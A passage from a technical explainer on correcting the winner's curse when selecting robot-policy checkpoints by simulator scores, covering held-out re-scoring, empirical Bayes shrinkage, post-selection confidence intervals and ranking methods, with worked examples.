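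The simulation does not show that real refugee matching fails. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the original study, re-examined its data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The predictive model had estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7 percent. Three methods that rely wholly or partly on observed outcomes gave estimates of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. The researchers found no evidence that the winner's curse had produced the original result, and suggested that their models may have underestimated the best matches.

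Their estimates make it unlikely that the gain was entirely illusory, but they don't rule out some inflation. The 95 percent interval around the 9.6-point estimate runs from −4.5 to 23.6, so the model could have overestimated the gain by several points without anyone being able to tell.

The result applies less strongly to a fixed pool of checkpoints. The refugee rule involves a separate choice for each of 1,000 people, and a different error can inflate the estimate behind each choice. A team ranking finished checkpoints chooses once, from 50 checkpoints, and if it trained them on real recordings, none was optimized against the simulator. In the running example, simulator error could add no more than about 11 points on average, even if all the checkpoints were equally good.

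Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin note that existing corrections work for a limited set of fixed options with unbiased estimates. A pool of checkpoints is a limited, fixed set, but its estimates are usually biased because the simulator's errors differ between policies. Their warning about second models therefore still applies, though the inflation is likely smaller. The warning is more relevant if the team trains its policies inside the simulator or picks a different checkpoint for each of many tasks.

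### Dividing the rollouts between choosing and reporting

Rollouts saved for the report can't be used to choose a checkpoint. With recorded data, this can be a significant loss. Full splitting in the refugee problem takes four separate samples: two to train the models, one to optimize the rule and one to evaluate it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that only the decisions and outcomes in the evaluation data have to stay hidden. Similarly, a robotics team may know which scenes it will use for the report, as long as it hasn't seen how the checkpoints perform in them.

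Re-scoring takes far fewer resources in a simulator, because only the winner needs new rollouts. The next table shows how 5,000 rollouts in the flawed simulator are divided in the running example.

| Rollouts per checkpoint for choosing | New rollouts of the winner | Winner's true rate | Reported score | Standard error of the re-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 66.5% | 79.3% | no re-score |
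| 98 | 100 | 66.5% | 73.0% | 4.4 points |
| 90 | 500 | 66.4% | 72.8% | 2.0 points |
| 80 | 1,000 | 66.3% | 72.6% | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 2,500 | 65.7% | 71.4% | 0.9 points |

Reserving ten of each checkpoint's rollouts for re-scoring the winner gives the winner 500 new rollouts and makes the scores used for choosing only 5 percent noisier. The winner's true rate falls by about 0.1 points, and the reported score falls by 6.5. If the simulator were right on average about every checkpoint, the winner's true rate under the same split would be about 67.8 percent, and its re-score would average the same.

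Reserving half of the budget to re-score the winner is wasteful in this example. It lowers the real performance of the selected policy by 0.8 points. It measures the winner's simulator score to within a point, but that score is still almost 6 points too high. After the first few hundred new rollouts, the money is better spent on a simulator with different errors, or on real trials, which show how much error remains.

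A team may prefer to re-score a shortlist and choose again. If five finalists would all score 72 percent in the long run, the highest of their new scores on 100 rollouts each would be about 5 points too high, so a third set of rollouts is needed to estimate the final winner's score. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate validation stage with a limit on the resources it uses, because the last policy of a training run, or the best one at periodic checks, can be considerably worse than the best policy the run produced. This stage improves the choice, but its top score is also likely to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

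## Shrinking the scores toward the group average

A team can also correct the winner's score without running any new rollouts. Shrinkage pulls every score toward the group's average, and does so more strongly when the scores are less reliable. In the running example with a faultless simulator, the top score averages 75.7 percent, and shrinkage lowers that average to 68.0 percent, which matches the winner's average true rate. If the simulator has errors of its own, the usual way of setting the amount of shrinkage corrects too little, and the team can't tell by how much from the simulator scores.

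### The formula

Let m be the average true rate in the group, A the variance of the true rates, and B the variance of the error in a score. Suppose ability and error both follow bell curves. Before the test, the probability of a true rate T is proportional to e^(−(T − m)²/2A). For a checkpoint with true rate T, the probability of a score S is proportional to e^(−(S − T)²/2B). By Bayes' rule, once the team has seen S, the probability of T is proportional to the product of the two. That product is another bell curve, and it peaks where

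(T − m)/A = (S − T)/B

Solving for T gives the corrected score:

corrected score = m + w × (S − m), where w = A/(A + B)

The weight w is the share of a checkpoint's lead that is real. In the running example with a perfect simulator, w is 25/49, or 0.51, so a score of 75.7 percent becomes 68.0 and a score of 50 becomes 54.9. The new bell curve has variance w × B, so the corrected score is typically off by about 3.5 points.

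Statisticians call the corrected score the posterior mean. It is the average true rate of all checkpoints that would get that score.

### Why the disappointment disappears

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse was to choose the option with the highest posterior mean and expect that value from it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this works. The scores determine which checkpoint the team will choose, and the average true rate of that checkpoint, given those scores, is its posterior mean by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, and so zero overall. No other rule can do better on average, because no other choice has a higher posterior mean.

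This is consistent with the theorem that the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high, because corrected scores are not unbiased in the theorem's sense. A checkpoint with a true rate of 70 percent gets raw scores that average 70 and corrected scores that average 65.1. Smith and Winkler explain that raw scores are right on average when the true rate is held fixed, while corrected scores are right on average when the set of scores is held fixed. The team needs the second property because it knows the scores but not the true rates.

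The proof holds only if the team's assumptions about the group are correct. If the team believed that the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, it would use a weight of 0.81 and expect 72.7 percent from a winner that averages 68.0 percent. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy for this reason, asking where the team is supposed to get the probability distributions.

### Estimating the weight from the scores themselves

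Empirical Bayes methods estimate the distribution from the data. The team can calculate the variance due to rollout noise with the formula p(1 − p)/n and measure the total variance of its 50 scores. With a faultless simulator, the scores have a variance of about 49 and the noise accounts for 24, which leaves 25 for true differences. Walters (2024) explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* that economists use the same approach to rate teachers, hospitals and judges, improving each estimate with information about the whole population. Fifty scores give only a rough estimate of the weight, which chance would put below 0.39 or above 0.59 in about a third of pools.

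The best-known version is the James–Stein estimator. Berger (2025) recounts its history in a talk: for one or two unknown averages, no estimator beats the raw measurements in every case, but James and Stein showed around 1960 that shrinkage does so for three or more. When the team shrinks toward the average of its own K scores, it needs at least four, and the weight is

w = 1 − (K − 3) × B / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their average)

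If the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large for every score, the corrected scores have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true rates are. *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2022) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who called this "the most striking theorem of post-war mathematical statistics". Efron and Morris applied the estimator and its generalizations to baseball averages, disease rates and a computer simulation, and in each case the mean squared error was less than half that of the raw averages. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any particular candidate, including the winner, because it concerns the total error over all candidates.

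Tweedie's formula drops the assumption that the true rates follow a bell curve:

corrected score = S + B × (slope of the logarithm of the scores' density at S)

If scores become rarer as they rise, a checkpoint that scored 75 is more likely to be a weaker one with good luck than a stronger one with bad luck, because weaker checkpoints are more common. The slope is negative there, so the formula lowers the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the slope is −(S − m)/(A + B), and the formula becomes the one above.

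The formula dates from 1956, and Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) developed it as a correction for selection. It uses only the density of the scores, so nobody has to know how the true values are distributed. Efron estimates that density by counting the scores in bins of equal width and fitting a smooth curve to the counts. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, describe how Efron tested the method on 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 values each, correcting the 20 highest and 20 lowest in each. García Rasines and Young find Efron's evidence convincing. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the method's use in genetics, where researchers estimate the effects of very many gene variants at once. A pool of 50 checkpoints is small for this method, because the winner is at the edge of the distribution, where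 the slope depends on a handful of scores.

### Success counts and unequal numbers of rollouts

Success rates come from counts, and a beta-binomial model handles counts directly. It describes the true rates by a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For x successes in n rollouts,

corrected rate = (x + a)/(n + a + b)

A beta distribution with an average of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points has a = 57 and b = 38. The correction therefore amounts to adding 95 imaginary rollouts, 57 of them successful. A checkpoint with 76 successes in 100 rollouts gets a corrected score of (76 + 57)/195, or 68.2 percent, which is the same result the bell-curve formula gives.

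The beta-binomial model matters more for rare events. Suppose the crash rates in a pool of driving policies average 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A policy with no crashes in 500 scenarios then gets a corrected crash rate of about 0.44 percent instead of zero.

If all checkpoints have the same number of rollouts and the team shrinks their scores toward the same average with the same weight, their order stays the same. Shrinking then improves the reported score but not the choice of checkpoint or the selection loss. With unequal numbers of rollouts, the order can change. Suppose checkpoint A succeeds in 19 of 25 rollouts (76 percent) and checkpoint B in 72 of 100 (72 percent). The corrected rates are (19 + 57)/120 = 63.3 percent for A and (72 + 57)/195 = 66.2 percent for B, so the team should choose B.

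A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how large the effect can be. Ten boxes of gold coins are labeled with estimates of their contents. One label, 50, is exact. The other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

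### Why the simulator scores can't supply the right weight

In the running example with a flawed simulator, the 50 scores have a variance of about 74, and the top score averages 79.3 percent. The team subtracts 24 for rollout noise and attributes the remaining 50 to true differences between checkpoints. This gives a weight of 50/74, or 0.68, and a corrected score of about 73 percent for the winner. But half of that 50 is policy-specific simulator error, so the right weight is 25/74, or 0.34, and the winner's true rate averages 66.5 percent.

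Re-scoring the winner with new rollouts also gives 73 percent, because both methods remove only the rollout noise.

Every row of the next table leads to the same distribution of simulator scores, so the team couldn't use those scores to work out which row it is in, even with a million checkpoints or a better statistical method.

| Standard deviation of true rates | Standard deviation of simulator error | Right weight | Winner's average true rate |
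| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 points | 0 | 0.68 | 73.1% |
| 6.1 points | 3.5 points | 0.51 | 69.8% |
| 5 points | 5 points | 0.34 | 66.5% |
| 3.5 points | 6.1 points | 0.17 | 63.3% |
| 0 | 7.1 points | 0 | 60.0% |

Empirical Bayes assumes the case in the first row of the table. The team can use it to answer Ben-Haim's question about rollout noise, whose size they can calculate, but not about simulator error, because they have no way to calculate how large that is.

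More rollouts make the mistake worse. With 1,000 per checkpoint, the noise variance falls to 2.4 and the estimated weight rises to 0.95, while the right weight is 0.48. The team therefore lowers the top score from 76.3 percent to only 75.6 percent, when it should lower it to 67.8 percent.

### Getting the missing variance from real trials

The team has to compare the simulator with reality to separate ability from simulator error. Suppose it runs real trials of several checkpoints and fits a straight line that predicts their real success rates from their simulator scores. If simulator error is unrelated to ability, the slope of this line averages 0.34, the right weight. Luck in the real trials makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. The height of the line also corrects for shared bias.

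The fitted slope also corrects for a simulator that compresses the differences between policies. With unlimited rollouts in the simulator that turns half of all failures into successes, the slope would be 2, so the correction would move the scores apart instead of closer together.

Measuring the slope takes many trials. If the team tested its ten highest and ten lowest scorers on 50 real trials each, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.14. That alone would make the winner's corrected score uncertain by 2.7 points. If the team ran all 1,000 trials on the winner instead, it would measure the winner's true rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, so estimating the slope is worthwhile mainly for a team that will use it for many similar pools.

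A slope estimated from policies that differ more widely would be too steep for this pool. In a pool with a true spread of 20 points, the same simulator and number of rollouts would give a weight of 0.89, which would put the winner here at 77 percent. The size of the simulator error may transfer better from earlier comparisons. If they had put it at 5 points, the team could subtract its square, 25, from the variance of the scores, along with the 24 for noise. Subtracting the full 25 would correct too much if closely related checkpoints share most of their errors.

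Roboticists already combine simulated and real results for other purposes. Kim and colleagues cite methods that pair real and simulated evaluations of a policy to estimate its average real performance with fewer real trials. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method for ranking policies that treats simulation results as imperfect prior information and combines them with hardware trials. According to the paper, teams usually summarize a policy's performance from only 20 to 30 real rollouts.

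The shrinkage formula can also combine the corrected score with the result of real trials, if the team knows the right weight. Suppose the winner's corrected score is 66.5 percent and it then succeeds in 62 of 100 real trials. The corrected score has an error variance of about 17 and the real result one of about 24, so the real result gets about 40 percent of the weight and the combined estimate is 64.7 percent.

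### Which group to shrink toward

Checkpoints with the same score can have different expected true rates if they belong to different groups. Suppose half of the 50 checkpoints come from a training recipe with an average true rate of 57 percent and half from one with an average of 63 percent, and the true rates within each recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points. With a perfect simulator and 100 rollouts per checkpoint, the weight on a checkpoint's own score is 16/40, or 0.4. A checkpoint that scores 72 percent then has an expected true rate of 63.0 percent if it comes from the weaker recipe and 66.6 percent if it comes from the stronger one. Grouping by recipe can therefore change the ranking even when every checkpoint has the same number of rollouts.

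The team can shrink the scores toward a fitted line instead of a group average. Morris described this option in a 1982 lecture to the American Statistical Association. For checkpoints from a single training run, the line could show how success changes with training time. The score of a checkpoint far above its neighbours would move toward theirs, and bad early checkpoints would no longer pull down the scores of late ones. But if the simulator increasingly overrates the policy as training continues, the line will rise with that error and shrinkage will preserve it.

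A team with few candidates may prefer to take the amount of shrinkage from past work. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) suggests estimating it from the signal-to-noise ratios typical of a research area. According to the paper, a broader reference group doesn't necessarily lead to less shrinkage. A robotics team's natural reference group would be the earlier pools of candidates it tested on real robots.

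Hierarchical models estimate the group's average and spread together with the individual rates. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), Gelman notes that both Smith and Winkler's paper and the 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu used this approach, and he regards the two papers' problems as cases of one general principle. The 2007 paper also used a parametric bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulating new data from a fitted model. The fitted model again has to be right. In the running example with a faultless simulator, treating the raw scores as the true rates would estimate the inflation at 6.3 points instead of 7.7, because the raw scores are too spread out.

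### Exceptional candidates and heavy tails

Shrinkage can underrate a checkpoint that really is exceptional. With a weight of 0.51, the corrected scores of a checkpoint with a true rate of 80 percent average about 70 percent. Efron and Morris found that the usual Bayes estimate has a large expected error when the true value is far from the group average, and they proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw score. One caps the size of the correction. If the cap were 4.9 points, the standard deviation of the noise, this checkpoint would get about 75 percent.

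Engineers at Meta have developed a smoother compromise for online experiments, where the company tests changes to its products and launches those that appear to work. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, estimate one variance A for all experiments from past results, then adjust it for each experiment. If d is the distance of a result from the assumed average, the method replaces A in the shrinkage formula with

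(d² + A)/4

Results near the average get a smaller variance and shrink more than usual, while extreme ones get a larger variance and shrink less. The correction falls to zero very far from the average. In the running example, where A = 25 and B = 24, the correction never exceeds 4.4 points.

Mudd and colleagues used simulations to compare their hybrid method with the raw estimates and with ordinary shrinkage. Ordinary shrinkage was best when the true effects followed the assumed bell curve. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it could be worse than no correction, and the hybrid method did better than both. The hybrid method also had less bias than ordinary shrinkage when the simulated company selected on two related measures but corrected only one. A robotics team would be in the same situation if it chose a checkpoint on both success and smoothness but corrected only the success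 rate.

They also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average difference from the repeat result was 0.00128 for the raw estimates, 0.00112 for ordinary shrinkage and 0.00101 for the hybrid method, which is 21 percent lower than for the raw estimates. In an earlier version of the paper by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), intervals meant to be right 90 percent of the time were right 92 percent of the time without any correction, which suggests that the winner's curse was mild in these experiments. Shrinkage improved the average prediction, but the results are weaker evidence about how well it corrects a winner from a large pool.

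In the running example with a faultless simulator, the hybrid method would lower the winner's score from 75.7 to 71.6 percent, about half of the necessary correction. It does worse when simulator errors cause the extreme scores. With the flaw that adds 20 points to the scores of 2 percent of checkpoints, a checkpoint that scores 85 percent has an average true rate of 63.5 percent. Ordinary shrinkage, with the weight estimated from the scores, would give about 74 percent. The hybrid method and Tweedie's formula would both give about 82 percent, because they treat an unusually high score as a sign of unusual ability. Meta's experiments measure real users, so an extreme result there is more likely to be real. A robotics team should exempt an extreme score from shrinkage only after watching the winner's videos or running some real trials.

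### Does a Bayesian have to correct for selection?

The shrinkage formula contains no term for the number of candidates, so a score of 75.7 percent gets the same correction whether the checkpoint was the only candidate or the best of 50. The statistician Philip Dawid defended this in 1994, arguing that Bayesian conclusions already take all of the data into account, so they do not change if the analyst picks the quantity to estimate after seeing the results.

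Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked the argument with a simulation. Each of 1,000 runs produced ten drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1 and whose measurements had an error variance of 4, so the right weight on each measurement was 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in half of the runs and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. A line fitted to the true effects against the measurements had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Winners have larger errors on average only because their measurements are higher, and the formula already subtracts more from higher measurements.

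Senn found the result disturbing because it depends heavily on the prior, the assumed distribution of true effects. An analyst who specifies a bell curve with a known average and spread claims to know the whole population of drugs in advance, so the other nine measurements add nothing. Senn then assumed that drugs come in classes with unknown averages. Under this assumption, the estimate for the winner depended on the number of other drugs and their results, though still not on the fact that it came first. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), Senn remarks that it might take hundreds or thousands of known true effects to learn as much about a population as an analyst who specifies the bell curve claims to know.

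Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, showed that the answer also depends on how the selection works. In one example, students' abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and are measured with an error variance of 1. Colleges admit students who measure above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a measurement of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the usual shrinkage estimate. In a second case, every student is measured repeatedly until the result is above 0, and a teacher sees only that result. For a measurement of 1, the teacher should predict 0.10. This prediction is lower because the teacher eventually sees a positive measurement for every weak student, while few weak students are admitted to college.

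Ranking 50 different checkpoints resembles the professor's case, so the team needs no further correction if its prior is right, while testing one checkpoint repeatedly and keeping only its best score resembles the teacher's case. Suppose the team runs five independent tests of one checkpoint, each with 100 rollouts in a faultless simulator, and records only the highest score, 68 percent. The usual formula gives an estimate of 64.1 percent. But the highest of five scores overstates any given checkpoint's true success rate by 5.7 points on average, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 62 percent. If the team had kept all five scores, it could have averaged them and applied the usual formula with the average's smaller noise.

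Scores also need a correction under a flat prior, which treats every true value as equally likely and so leaves the raw scores unchanged. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so for 95 percent of the selected values under the correct prior, but for only 65 percent under the flat one. García Rasines concludes that the choice of prior matters more after selection than before it, because a flat prior implies that the true value is probably large enough to make selection harmless.

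Even the correct prior guarantees accuracy only on average over many candidates. In another example, García Rasines shows that accuracy varies much more with the true value after selection, and is worst for values that are seldom selected. If a weak checkpoint wins through exceptional luck, its corrected score will usually still be too high, even though the corrected scores of winners are right on average.

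## Estimates and intervals that allow for the selection

Shrinkage gives correct results for winners only if the team's assumptions about the whole pool are correct. Post-selection inference needs no assumption about how good the checkpoints are. It uses only the scores and the size and correlation of their noise to produce intervals that contain the winner's long-run simulator score with a stated probability. This is the score the winner would reach with unlimited rollouts, and it equals the true success rate if the simulator is faultless.

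An ordinary 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of a score. Around the winner of 50 equally good checkpoints with independent noise, it misses the long-run score whenever the largest of the 50 errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.975, so the interval contains the long-run score with probability 0.975^50, or about 28 percent. With 10 checkpoints, coverage is 78 percent. With two, it is still 95 percent, because the higher of two scores is far too high more often but far too low less often, and the two changes cancel. In the running example with a faultless simulator, where the checkpoints differ in quality, coverage is about 69 percent.

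Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, found the same pattern in simulations with 2, 10 and 50 options. The ordinary interval's coverage recovered only when one option was clearly better than the rest. They developed three replacements for that interval. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version of the paper in 2024.

### Conditional inference

Suppose the winner of 50 checkpoints scored 79 percent, the runner-up scored 77, and each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the scores are independent, the runner-up's score affects the distribution of the winner's score only by setting a minimum, since the winner had to score above 77 to win. If we repeated the winner's test many times, kept the other 49 scores unchanged, and counted only the tests it won, its scores would follow a bell curve cut off below 77.

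The conditional method looks for the long-run score L that would make 79 the median of this cut-off curve. If Q(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds z, the condition is

Q((79 − L)/4.9) / Q((77 − L)/4.9) = 1/2

A checkpoint with a long-run score of 72 percent would score above 77 in 15.4 percent of tests and above 79 in half as many, 7.7 percent, so the estimate is about 72 percent. Estimates made this way are too high as often as too low, whatever the long-run scores are.

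Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95 percent interval, here 34 and 88 percent. The interval is so wide because the winner only just cleared the floor. A strong checkpoint would usually clear it by more, so the narrow margin suggests a weak one, but it gives little indication of how weak. If a checkpoint with a long-run score of 40 or 60 happened to reach 77, it probably would not get much further.

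### Projection and the hybrid

Projection makes the intervals wide enough that, with probability 0.95, all 50 contain their candidates' long-run scores. The winner's interval therefore contains its long-run score with at least that probability, whichever checkpoint wins. For independent scores, each interval extends c = 3.28 standard errors on either side of the observed score, so the winner's is 79 ± 16, or 63 to 95 percent. The width doesn't depend on how close the runner-up is, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates, with c reaching only 4.05 for 1,000 candidates.

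The hybrid method starts with a projection interval at a stricter level. Andrews and colleagues suggest using a tenth of the permitted error, which gives a 99.5 percent interval, here 60 to 98 percent. The method then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming that the long-run score lies in this interval. It slightly adjusts the levels at the two ends to keep the total chance of a miss at or below 5 percent. The result always lies inside the projection interval, so a close runner-up can no longer make it arbitrarily wide.

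The next table keeps the winner at 79 percent and changes only the runner-up's score.

| Runner-up | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78% | 63% | below 0 to 86% | 60 to 86% |
| 77% | 72% | 34 to 88% | 60 to 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 56 to 88% | 61 to 89% |
| 70% | 79% | 67 to 89% | 67 to 89% |
| 60% | 79% | 69 to 89% | 69 to 89% |

When the runner-up is far behind, the correction vanishes and both intervals are practically the ordinary one of 69 to 89 percent. But close finishes are common. In the running example with a perfect simulator, the top two of 50 scores are 2.8 points apart on average and less than 2 points apart about half the time. Scores on 100 rollouts are whole percentages, so two checkpoints can also tie for first, and then the conditional equation has no solution.

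In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, the conditional interval was typically shorter than the projection interval when one option led the rest by more than four standard errors, but it could be much longer when the options were close. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the conditional interval's average length is infinite. In the same simulations by Andrews and colleagues, with 50 options, the hybrid interval's median length was shorter than the projection interval's at every gap tested between the best option and the rest. The conditional estimate removes the bias but adds noise, and its typical error was larger than that of the uncorrected top score when the options were nearly equal.

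### Two kinds of guarantee

The conditional interval contains the winner's long-run score 95 percent of the time for each possible winner separately. The projection and hybrid intervals guarantee this coverage only on average over all the checkpoints that might have won. If a much worse checkpoint wins through exceptional luck, they will almost certainly miss its long-run score. Their average coverage still reaches 95 percent because such wins are rare.

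*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a drug trial to explain the choice between the conditional and average guarantees. A claim made about drug A because it won needs the conditional guarantee, but the average guarantee can be enough for a claim about whichever treatment won. If a robotics team selects a new checkpoint every month and wants 95 percent of its announced intervals to contain the true value, it needs only the average guarantee, so it can use the hybrid.

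### A fundraising experiment

Andrews and colleagues applied the methods to an experiment in which a charity sent letters to 50,083 earlier donors. A third of the donors got a standard letter, and the rest got one of 36 letters offering to match their gift on different terms. The best letter raised $1.52 per person, with an ordinary interval of $0.83 to $2.20, and the runner-up raised $1.51. The conditional estimate was −$7.49, with an interval of −$47.66 to $1.42, although donations cannot be negative. The hybrid estimate was $0.20, with an interval of $0.19 to $1.47. The projection interval was $0.40 to $2.63.

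They also resampled the data 10,000 times, treating the original averages as the true values. The uncorrected estimate was too high practically every time, by a median of 61 cents. The ordinary interval contained the true value 92 percent of the time overall, but only 65 percent of the time when one of the middling letters won. The hybrid and conditional intervals contained it 97 percent of the time, and the projection interval practically always did.

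Both corrected estimates were too low by a median of 18 cents. The methods assume the noise follows a bell curve, but each letter brought in only about 20 gifts from some 930 people, so the averages were heavily skewed, as low crash counts are.

### When checkpoints share scenes

The calculation for 79 and 77 percent assumes independent scores. If all checkpoints start from the same scenes, part of the winner's luck also raised the runner-up's score, and the floor moves. For two scores with equal noise and correlation ρ, the general formula of Andrews and colleagues reduces to

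floor = winner's score − (winner's score − rival's score)/(1 − ρ)

If the runner-up scores 77 percent and its score has a correlation of 0.5 with the winner's, it sets the floor at 75 percent, the same floor as an independent runner-up at 75. This raises the estimate from 72 to 77 percent, so a team that ignored the shared scenes would correct too much. If several checkpoints set floors, the highest applies, even if it doesn't come from the runner-up. For example, a third checkpoint at 76 percent whose score is independent of the winner's would raise the floor to 76.

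The conditional and hybrid methods need the correlation between the winner's score and every other score, which the team has to estimate from its 100 scenes. Projection doesn't need these correlations if it uses the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the 50 intervals a fiftieth of the permitted error probability and is valid under any dependence between the scores. The correction raises the half-width only from 3.28 to 3.29 standard errors if the scores are independent. The increase is larger if they are strongly correlated, because a team that knew the correlations could then use a shorter interval.

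### Leaving out candidates that could not have won

A projection interval allows for all 50 checkpoints, even those with no realistic chance of winning. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) uses a small part of the permitted error to find the candidates that could plausibly have won, and the rest to cover those candidates simultaneously. A candidate counts as plausible if its score is within four half-widths of the top score, where the half-width comes from a projection interval at the small error level. If that level is 0.5 percent, four half-widths are 76 points in the running example, so all 50 checkpoints count as plausible and the resulting interval is no narrower than the projection interval.

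The method helps when the noise is small and the pool contains obvious failures. With 1,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the limit falls to 24 points. If 40 of the 50 checkpoints are early ones that trail by more than 24 points, the half-width drops from 5.1 to 4.4 points.

The "zoom correction" from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) works under any dependence between the scores and does not split the permitted error in this way. Its interval approaches the ordinary one when one candidate stands out. In the running example, though, it is nearly the projection interval, because the simplest version of the correction lowers the bottom end by the full Bonferroni amount unless some checkpoint trails by more than 64 points. When the noise is normally distributed with known correlations, Zrnic and Fithian found that the hybrid was usually the most precise, and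 they suggest starting it from a zoom interval.

Bakshi and colleagues change the selection itself. The team picks a checkpoint at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(score/(τ × spread of the scores))

so that the top scorer is the likeliest choice but not a certain one. Because the team knows these probabilities exactly, it can calculate the conditional interval without a hard floor, and a close runner-up no longer makes the interval explode. In their first example, the usual conditional intervals were about six times as long.

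The added noise makes the choice slightly worse. On average, the chosen checkpoint's score falls short of the top score by at most τ × ln K standard deviations of the scores. With 50 checkpoints, limiting this shortfall to half a standard deviation gives τ = 0.128. If the standard deviation is 8.6 points, a runner-up 2 points behind would then be about a sixth as likely to be picked as the top scorer. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) develops another conditional interval for winners selected with added noise.

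### Several winners and whole rankings

A team that reports five finalists, or the best checkpoint for each of ten tasks, needs intervals that are all correct together. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility*, note that the conditional and hybrid methods do not extend easily to this case, because the truncated normal distribution then has many dimensions. Their method first uses the differences between scores to find the likely winners, then applies a Bonferroni-type correction over those alone. It reduced the combined size of the intervals by up to 34.5 percent compared with projection.

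In the microcredit example, the new method's intervals were only about 2 percent shorter than those from projection. Four of the six studies had reported statistically significant effects of small loans on households, and two of these remained significant under the new method. Each method gave all four studies intervals of the same width, although the studies' standard errors differed by a factor of more than ten. The Mongolian study lost its significance because of this shared width, even though its estimate was four standard errors from zero. A team with unequal numbers of rollouts per checkpoint should therefore scale each checkpoint's interval to its own noise.

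Selection also distorts the rest of a ranking. In *Inference for Losers*, Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) note that estimates are biased upward near the top of a ranking and downward near the bottom, and they give corrected estimates and intervals for every position. In the running example, the lowest of the 50 scores is too low, on average, by the same amount that the highest is too high. A team that discards a training recipe because its checkpoint came last should expect that checkpoint to be better than its score indicates.

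### Which checkpoint is the best

An interval for the winner's score does not show whether the winner is the best candidate. To address that question, a team can compute a confidence set, a list of checkpoints that contains the best one with, say, 95 percent probability. The zoom correction builds this set by keeping every candidate within two half-widths of the top score. In the running example with a flawed simulator, two half-widths is 32 points, which excludes only about three of the 50 checkpoints.

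On leaderboards with far more data, the lists are short. For win rates on Chatbot Arena, the zoom correction left six language models that might be the best, and a Bonferroni correction left nine. The six included an early version of GPT-3.5, presumably because it had faced weaker opponents. With scores adjusted for opponents' strength, only one model remained.

In *Winners with Confidence*, Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) developed a test for this problem, and it works with many candidates and many ties. CRAN's *Package {argminCS}* takes a table of losses with one row per test item and one column per model. A robotics team could enter its 100 shared scenes as rows and its 50 checkpoints as columns, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) warns that one of the test's assumptions may fail when the columns are highly correlated, as those of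 neighbouring checkpoints often are.

The order of candidates is often harder to establish than the quality of a selected group. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, by Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, constructs confidence sets for each candidate's rank. According to Andrews and colleagues, such methods can establish very little about which Seattle neighbourhoods are best for children's later incomes, although the top third by estimated income is clearly better than average as a group.

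*AnyRank* uses real trials to limit the chance of any mistake in a whole ranking. It splits the ranking into pairwise comparisons that share one error allowance, 10 percent in most of its experiments. Once a pair is decided, its share of the allowance passes to the others. The method chooses which policy to run next, and the team can stop at any time and keep a valid partial ranking. On real robot data, it needed up to 50 percent fewer trials than a Bonferroni correction.

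The method uses simulator scores only to decide how to divide the allowance at the start, so a bad simulator wastes trials but does not invalidate the result. In one test, the simulator scores had a correlation of 0.05 with real performance among the six best policies. In another test, on towel folding, a simulator with a correlation of 0.89 reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

A full ranking still takes many real evaluations. After 5,106 of them on seven policies, *AnyRank* could separate the two weakest from the rest but could not order the other five, whose average progress scores lay between 0.40 and 0.46. Fifty checkpoints form 1,225 pairs, many of them closer in score than those five. The guarantee also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same distribution of tasks and environments.

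### Bootstrap correction

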